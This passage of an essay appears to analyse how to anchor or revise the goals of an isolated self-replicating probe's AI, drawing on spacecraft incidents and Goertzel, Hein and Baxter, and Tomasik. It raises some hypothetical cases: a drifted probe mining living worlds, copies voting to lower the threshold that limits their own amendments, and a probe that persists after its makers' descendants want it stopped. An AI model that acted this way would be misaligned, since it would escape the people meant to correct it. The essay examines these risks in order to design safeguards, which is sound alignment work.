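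In Goertzel's test for possession, researchers would copy a system into a sandbox, delete the goal's statement or some of the memories that support it, and measure how quickly the goal returns. They would then check whether the results predict recovery from kinds of damage they hadn't tried. He believes that his OmegaClaw agents, which revise their own goals, can possess goals in this sense because the goals pervade their long-term memory. He says that the theorems are done and the experiments will follow, but that nobody has yet measured this in any of the agents.

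The test could be useful to a probe's makers even if the theory needs changes. Goertzel notes that repair may regrow different values after the same damage, depending on which memories survive, and that this exposes an ambiguity in the original goal. If the makers delete the probe's definition of "living" and let it regrow, one copy might rebuild it from memories of carbon-based cells and another from memories of things that inherit variations. The copies would disagree about whether the mat of crystals is alive, and the makers could settle the question before launch.

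Repair also needs resources. In Goertzel's software, repair competes with other work for computing time, so a goal can fade simply because the system is busy. He would guarantee repair a minimum share of that time. The probe's third instruction would especially need this guarantee, because the instruction contributes nothing to mining or construction and may not affect any decision for thousands of years.

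A reader of Goertzel's essay objected that the dial measures movement away from the present goal without distinguishing damage from justified revision, so the system might mistake a correction to a deeply held value for damage and undo it. Goertzel's gate compares disruption with repair capacity, so it doesn't resolve this problem. Wang and colleagues, who proposed separate loops for maintaining and revising goals, warn that combining them leads to either excessive rigidity or uncontrolled drift.

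For an isolated probe, the more serious danger is that repair restores a drifted version of a goal. After nine barren systems, the memories that support the third instruction would mostly be of short surveys that found nothing. If the instruction were lost, the probe might rebuild it from those memories as "disturb no living world that a brief look reveals". The probe could prevent this by using the reference specification to repair the wording and the launch software's original examples to repair the meaning of "living", without drawing on its own memories.

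## What does anchoring cost when no one can intervene?

Anchors keep a probe's goals in place by blocking changes, including some that would have been improvements. On Earth, people can relax a safeguard that gets in the way, but the makers of an isolated probe have to accept its drawbacks before launch. Mistakes in the founding goals become permanent, old rules have to cover new situations, resets discard useful learning, and a false alarm can halt a mission that nobody can restart.

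### How much spacecraft rely on outside repair

Today's spacecraft depend on people who can repair them remotely. Pujari, Imken and Lightsey (2019), in *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft*, used records of 240 times that 21 interplanetary craft entered safe mode and waited for help from the ground. According to Gereshes' *Missed Thrust Events in Deep Space Trajectories* (2019), a spacecraft has a 60% chance of entering safe mode within 200 days. If that rate stayed constant, a craft would enter safe mode about 170 times on a century-long voyage. Operations caused some of the recorded events, and an isolated probe might avoid those, but it would have to recover by itself from events caused by hardware, software or the environment.

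The repair of Voyager 1's memory shows what a recovery can involve. When its data became unreadable, the probe was some 24 billion kilometres from Earth but could still receive commands. Engineers traced the fault to the one of its three computers that packages data for transmission (NASA, 2024). EEJournal reports that on 1 March 2024 they sent a "poke", a command that made this computer jump to a different point in its program. Two days later, one part of the reply differed from the rest of the garbled stream. It wasn't in the normal format either, but an engineer with the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of antennas for distant craft, decoded it and found a readout of the computer's memory.

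The readout led the engineers to the failed chip. A particle from space might have hit it, or it might have worn out after 46 years. The engineers had to split up the lost code, move it, and update every reference to its old location. They moved the part that packages engineering data first, on 18 April. A signal takes 22.5 hours each way, and on 20 April the team could check the craft's health for the first time in five months. They still had to move the code for the science data.

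A rule to restore the original memory after any corruption would have prevented this repair, because the probe would have kept writing the lost code to the dead chip. The engineers succeeded because they knew what the code was for and could judge whether a rearranged version would do the same job. They were also close enough to experiment. The two exchanges of signals took less than four days, but would take forty years with a probe ten light-years away.

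Outside help can also dwindle while a spacecraft is still in contact. Ludwig and Taylor report in *Voyager Telecommunications* that the Voyager project cut its flight team from about 300 people in 1989 to 10 in 2002, and that low staffing has since limited its response to faults.

After Voyager 2's radio receivers developed serious faults in 1978, engineers loaded a fixed programme of observations for the craft to carry out if it could no longer receive commands. The programme aimed only for the minimum acceptable science, at planets whose positions astronomers could calculate years ahead. A fixed plan was reasonable for that job, but it would suit a visit to an unknown planetary system much less well.

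### Old rules in new places

A fixed rule can fail even on a planet that people have studied for centuries. In December 1999, according to NASA's *Significant Incidents In Uncrewed Missions*, Mars Polar Lander's software registered vibrations from the deployment of the landing gear as touchdown and shut down the engine while the craft was still too high. The lander's goal hadn't changed, but its designers hadn't allowed for the vibrations, and nobody on Earth could have restarted the engine in time.

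How much freedom a probe needs depends on its mission. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) distinguishes four types of probe. An Explorer carries out a science mission that people defined in advance, in a star system whose properties they largely know. A Philosopher devises its own science programme in unexplored circumstances and may build copies of itself. A Founder prepares habitats for people, perhaps by altering a whole planet, and an Ambassador makes contact with extraterrestrials.

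To compare the probes' abilities, Hein and Baxter use a measure that Goertzel proposed:

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) · γ(g, μ) · V(π, μ, g)

Here V is how well the agent π can be expected to achieve goal g in environment μ, and ν and γ weight the environments and goals. They assume that an Explorer's performance falls almost to zero wherever the environment doesn't resemble its training data. Equipment for making new tools would give it more possible actions, but wouldn't remove this limit.

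Imagine that an Explorer scores 0.9 in familiar surroundings and 0 elsewhere, while a Philosopher scores 0.8 everywhere because it spends some of its resources on planning. The Explorer does better if more than 89% of its surroundings are familiar. That might be true at Alpha Centauri, where Hein and Baxter expect astronomers to have studied the target bodies well before launch. It's very unlikely to be true at a thousand stars. (A real Explorer's performance would probably decline by degrees, which would make it more competitive than this.)

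Hein and Baxter suggest that a Gödel machine could run a Philosopher, and argue that it would score at least as high as an Explorer because it changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. But it could also change its utility function, so a higher score is reassuring only if it still measures the goals its makers chose. Hein and Baxter leave open how anyone could ensure that the machine would take no harmful action.

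The example probe has an Explorer's fixed mission but needs much of a Philosopher's freedom to carry it out. Hein and Baxter consider adapting the probe's design to the resources of each star system the main challenge for a self-replicating probe's AI. Makers who wanted to freeze the manufacturing methods would have to choose very general ones. Sintering, which fuses powder with heat, works on many kinds of loose rock and dust, but general processes may produce weaker parts than specialised processes do.

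### When the founding goal is wrong

Anchoring also preserves whatever the makers got wrong. Suppose the probe finds a planet whose inhabitants died out long ago and left cities full of refined metal. The instruction to disturb no living world doesn't protect a dead one, so the probe may dismantle the cities for parts. If its makers forgot about ruins, the probes will repeat the mistake in every system they reach.

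Even if the makers state a goal correctly, their descendants might also come to reject it. Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, notes that medieval European peasants might be horrified by modern tolerance and lack of religion. He expects the values of our distant descendants to differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of mammals 50 million years ago. A probe that kept its goals for that long could still be doing exactly what its makers intended after their descendants wanted it stopped.

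Letting the probe revise its goals would correct only some kinds of mistake. If the makers wrongly assumed that all life needs liquid water, the probe could discover the error with its instruments. But it can't measure what the makers would have wanted done with a ruined city. A revised goal would be a guess unless stored records, such as laws that protected ancient sites on Earth, suggested an answer.

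Some mistakes matter little even if they last forever. Forethought points out that a system for preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction doesn't have to handle every borderline case as its creators would have, as long as it stops all the egregious ones. A system with a crude definition of life could protect every forest and ocean full of animals while misclassifying the mat of mineral crystals.

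### Lost lessons and false alarms

Resetting a probe, or building its successor from a frozen seed, removes useful skills along with bad habits. If each new probe takes ten years to learn how to drill the local ice and spends fifty years in a system, it loses a fifth of its working time to relearning. Passing on testable facts reduces this loss, but it helps less with rare dangers. A probe that barely survives a violent flare from a small star gains important information about such stars, but its successor can't safely repeat the experience to confirm it.

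A protective shutdown interrupts a system's useful work even when it goes as planned. NASA reports that the Jupiter orbiter Juno entered safe mode in April 2025 about an hour before a close pass of the planet, and again 45 minutes after it. Each time, the craft rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna at Earth, as designed. The science instruments stayed off for the rest of the flyby. People then restored normal communication, so Juno missed some observations but its mission continued.

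A shutdown can also make it harder for outsiders to help. In October 2024, according to Gizmodo, Voyager 1's fault protection system turned off its main transmitter. The craft switched to a weaker one that it hadn't used since 1981, and engineers weren't sure they could detect the signal from so far away.

For an isolated probe, even a small rate of false alarms could be disastrous. Suppose an audit in each star system detects 99% of lasting goal changes and wrongly raises the alarm on 1% of sound probes. If one probe in 1,000 has changed, about ten in eleven alarms will be false. If each alarm caused a permanent shutdown, only 37% of sound probes would still be running after 100 systems. Requiring a second independent audit to confirm the alarm would raise that to 99%, while detection would fall only from 99% to 98%. This works only if the two audits don't share flaws.

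A fleet can survive random false alarms much better than a single probe. If 1% of probes shut down in each round and the rest double in number, after 37 rounds the fleet will be 69% of the size it would have reached without false alarms. A false alarm with a shared cause is far more dangerous. If the light of a certain kind of star triggers a flaw in the launch software, every probe that visits such a star will halt.

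### A worked comparison

Consider a probe that meets 1,000 new situations. If its makers freeze its rule for handling them, it errs in 50. If it revises the rule in every new situation, it errs in only 10 as long as its goals stay sound, but each revision has a 0.1% risk of changing its goals for good. The chance of at least one lasting change is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

This doesn't settle which design is better, because that depends on what the probe does after a change. On average, 368 of the 1,000 situations come after the first lasting change. If a changed probe errs in fewer than about 12% of those, revision still produces fewer errors overall. The threshold depends strongly on the length of the mission:

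| New situations | Errors with a frozen rule | Chance of a lasting change with revision | Average number of situations after the change | Highest error rate after the change at which revision still does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 9.5% | 5 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 63% | 368 | 12% |
| 10,000 | 500 | Over 99.99% | 9,001 | 5.4% |

On a short mission, the probe will probably finish before its goals change, so the ability to adapt is worth the risk. On a very long mission, the probe faces nearly every situation after its goals have changed. Allowing revision is then better only if the changed probe performs about as well as the frozen rule, which errs in 5% of cases.

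Counting errors gives a wasted drill bit the same weight as a ruined biosphere. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 situations involve living worlds, and a lasting change makes the probe mine every living world it meets but doesn't affect its other work.

| Design | Errors in 990 ordinary situations | Living worlds disturbed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything frozen | 49.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything open to revision | 9.9 | 3.7 |
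| Prohibition frozen, methods open to revision | 9.9 | 0.5 |

Revising everything produces far fewer errors than freezing everything (about 14 against 50), but it disturbs more than seven times as many living worlds. Freezing everything is better if disturbing one living world is worse than about 12 ordinary errors, and makers who cared enough to include the third instruction would surely think it is. But if ordinary errors could destroy the probe, revising everything might be better.

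The risk per revision matters more than anything else in the example, and nobody has measured it for a machine like this. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI that makes a billion self-modifications without proving them correct is guaranteed to go wrong, because each has an independent chance of failure. That follows if the chance never falls below some fixed level. But if the risk started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of its value with each revision, the total risk would stay below 10% however many revisions the probe made. The probe could also revise its rule only in the 50 situations where the old one fails. The risk of a lasting change would then be about 5%, but the probe would have to recognise those situations in advance.

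### Compromises

The last row of the table, which freezes the prohibition but lets the methods change, resembles Hein and Baxter's Philosopher, which plans its own exploration within "philosophical parameters such as planetary protection". The figures assume that no revision to the methods can weaken the prohibition, although shortening the surveys would.

A frozen prohibition also needs a threshold for doubt. No survey can completely rule out life on a moon, so a probe that took the third instruction literally could never mine anything. The makers might allow mining when the chance of life is below 1 in 10,000, but a threshold that seems cautious for one probe may be reckless for its descendants. At that threshold, one probe that mines 1,000 moons would mine at most 0.1 inhabited moons on average. A fleet of its descendants that mines one moon in each of 100 billion systems could mine up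 to 10 million inhabited moons.

Hein and Baxter suggest settling a similar trade-off for the Ambassador before launch, with a publicly debated protocol to guide its AI in weighing the opportunities of contact against the risks of exposing Earth. That seems a good model for the third instruction too, because the makers would have to argue about doubtful cases while they could still change its wording.

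The makers could instead let the probe amend its goals if enough copies of its launch software agree. Because the makers wrote this rule, such an amendment would be authorised and wouldn't count as goal drift. For example, five copies could vote, each with an independent 10% chance of misjudging an amendment.

| Votes needed | Harmful amendments approved | Good amendments rejected |
|---|---|---|
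| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring unanimity protects very well against mistakes that the copies don't share, but it also blocks two in every five good amendments. The makers would also have to prevent the copies from amending the voting rule itself. Otherwise, the copies could first vote to lower the threshold and then pass a change that would previously have failed.

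Separate probes might adopt different amendments. Forethought suggests that civilisations that spread apart and meet again could use perfectly preserved procedures to settle differences in how they pursue their goals. Probes could carry such procedures too, but two that never met would keep applying different rules.

Defaulting to inaction works if waiting does little harm. For example, a probe in a stable orbit can leave a doubtful moon alone for a century. If 30% of systems offered only doubtful sites and the probes built nothing there, the fleet would need about 48 rounds to reach the size it would otherwise reach in 37. The makers could probably accept that delay. But a single probe that started in such a system might never build a successor.

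But inaction is not always safe. Mars Polar Lander crashed because it shut off its engine. A probe halfway down to a moon can't stop, and if it crashes, it may contaminate the moon it was supposed to protect. It has to resolve any uncertainty before the descent, and its designers have to specify what it should do while it waits, such as staying in orbit and continuing to map.

Authority can also expire, which limits how long a mistake lasts. Voyager 2 had a small version of this safeguard. In July 2023 a mistaken command turned its antenna away from Earth, but the craft was due to realign itself in mid-October even if engineers did nothing. They planned to "shout" a command at it from a large antenna, and by 4 August it was sending data again (NASA, 2023).

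A probe's permission to mine could lapse in a similar way. If each system carried a 0.1% risk of a lasting goal change, a permission that lasted for 10 systems would limit the total risk to about 1%, and one that lasted for 105 would limit it to about 10%. Nobody could renew the permission, so expiry would stop sound probes as well as drifted ones. The makers could reduce this loss by letting only the dangerous permissions lapse. An old probe might keep mapping for thousands of years after it lost permission to mine or build.

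### Is stability worth having?

In their Forethought analysis, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that locking in bad values could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. But they add that people might want some things to last, such as basic human rights, and that some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking over for good. They find it plausible that an institution should resist every change except those from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting and moral reflection. An isolated probe can't consult voters at home, so of these two sources it has only reflection.

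They also describe the drawbacks of complete stability. A civilisation that halted technological progress to protect its values might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Complete stability might also require an institution to avoid philosophical questions. If careful reflection would eventually lead institutions with very different values to the same conclusions, an institution could keep its original values only by refusing to reflect. The probe faces a more practical danger. If it stopped learning, its goals might stay intact, but the mission would end at the first fault or unfamiliar ore that its launch software couldn't handle.

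Tomasik is unsure whether advanced civilisations will manage to preserve their goals at all, and leans towards thinking it's pretty hard. He accepts that agents which care about outcomes have a strong incentive to protect their goals, as the theorem on realistic agents showed for an ideal case. He also compares stable goals to a hole on a golf course. A ball that rolls around long enough may fall in and then stay there until something outside knocks it out.

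Against this, Tomasik argues that advanced AI may be more like a society than a single agent, with many parts that have conflicting goals and no overall utility function to preserve. Software is also much easier to edit than a brain, so its goals could change faster than human values ever did. He also suspects that the more freely a system can learn, the harder it is to prove things about it. If so, better engineering could reduce how much anchoring limits learning, but could never remove the limit entirely.

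Some of these arguments apply less to one carefully designed probe than to a whole civilisation. Tomasik thinks goal preservation may be feasible for a unified agent with a precisely specified utility function, if anyone can build one. A fleet of probes is more like a civilisation. Tomasik quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks AIs whose values sit in small, redundant and insulated parts may drift much less internally, but still expects their values to drift through competition and shifts in influence. A fleet's mix of goals could change in this way even if no surviving probe's goals changed.

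Eventual lock-in is also less reassuring than it seems, because the goals stay wherever they have drifted to, like a ball that has fallen into a golf hole. Tomasik expects a lot of drift before any civilisation locks in its goals, perhaps enough to make them almost completely alien to us. This is an argument for anchoring a probe's goals at launch instead of hoping that they will settle later.

The case for fixed goals depends on how likely the makers are to have made a serious mistake. Let m be that chance, r the chance that revision would correct the mistake, and l the chance that revision would ruin a sound goal. Freezing the goals ends well with probability 1 − m, and revising them ends well with probability (1 − m)(1 − l) + m·r. Revision is better only if

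m · r > (1 − m) · l

If revision would correct half of all serious mistakes and ruin 5% of sound goals, it is worth allowing once the chance of a serious mistake exceeds about 9%. If the risk of ruining sound goals is 63%, as in the worked comparison, that chance would have to exceed 39%, even if revision corrected every mistake. Isolation further weakens the case for revision because revision is unlikely to correct mistakes that only new information about the makers' wishes could expose.

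The makers could improve these odds by fixing the goals gradually. Forethought notes that an institution doesn't have to decide at the start what to lock in, and can increase its stability as it becomes more confident. A probe is not yet isolated in its first decades, so its makers could still respond to its early reports and send a signed amendment to protect ruins. Before launch, they could set a date after which the probe would accept no more amendments. A later date would give them more time to find mistakes, but would also expose the probe for longer to forged amendments and to genuine ones from successors whose own goals had drifted.
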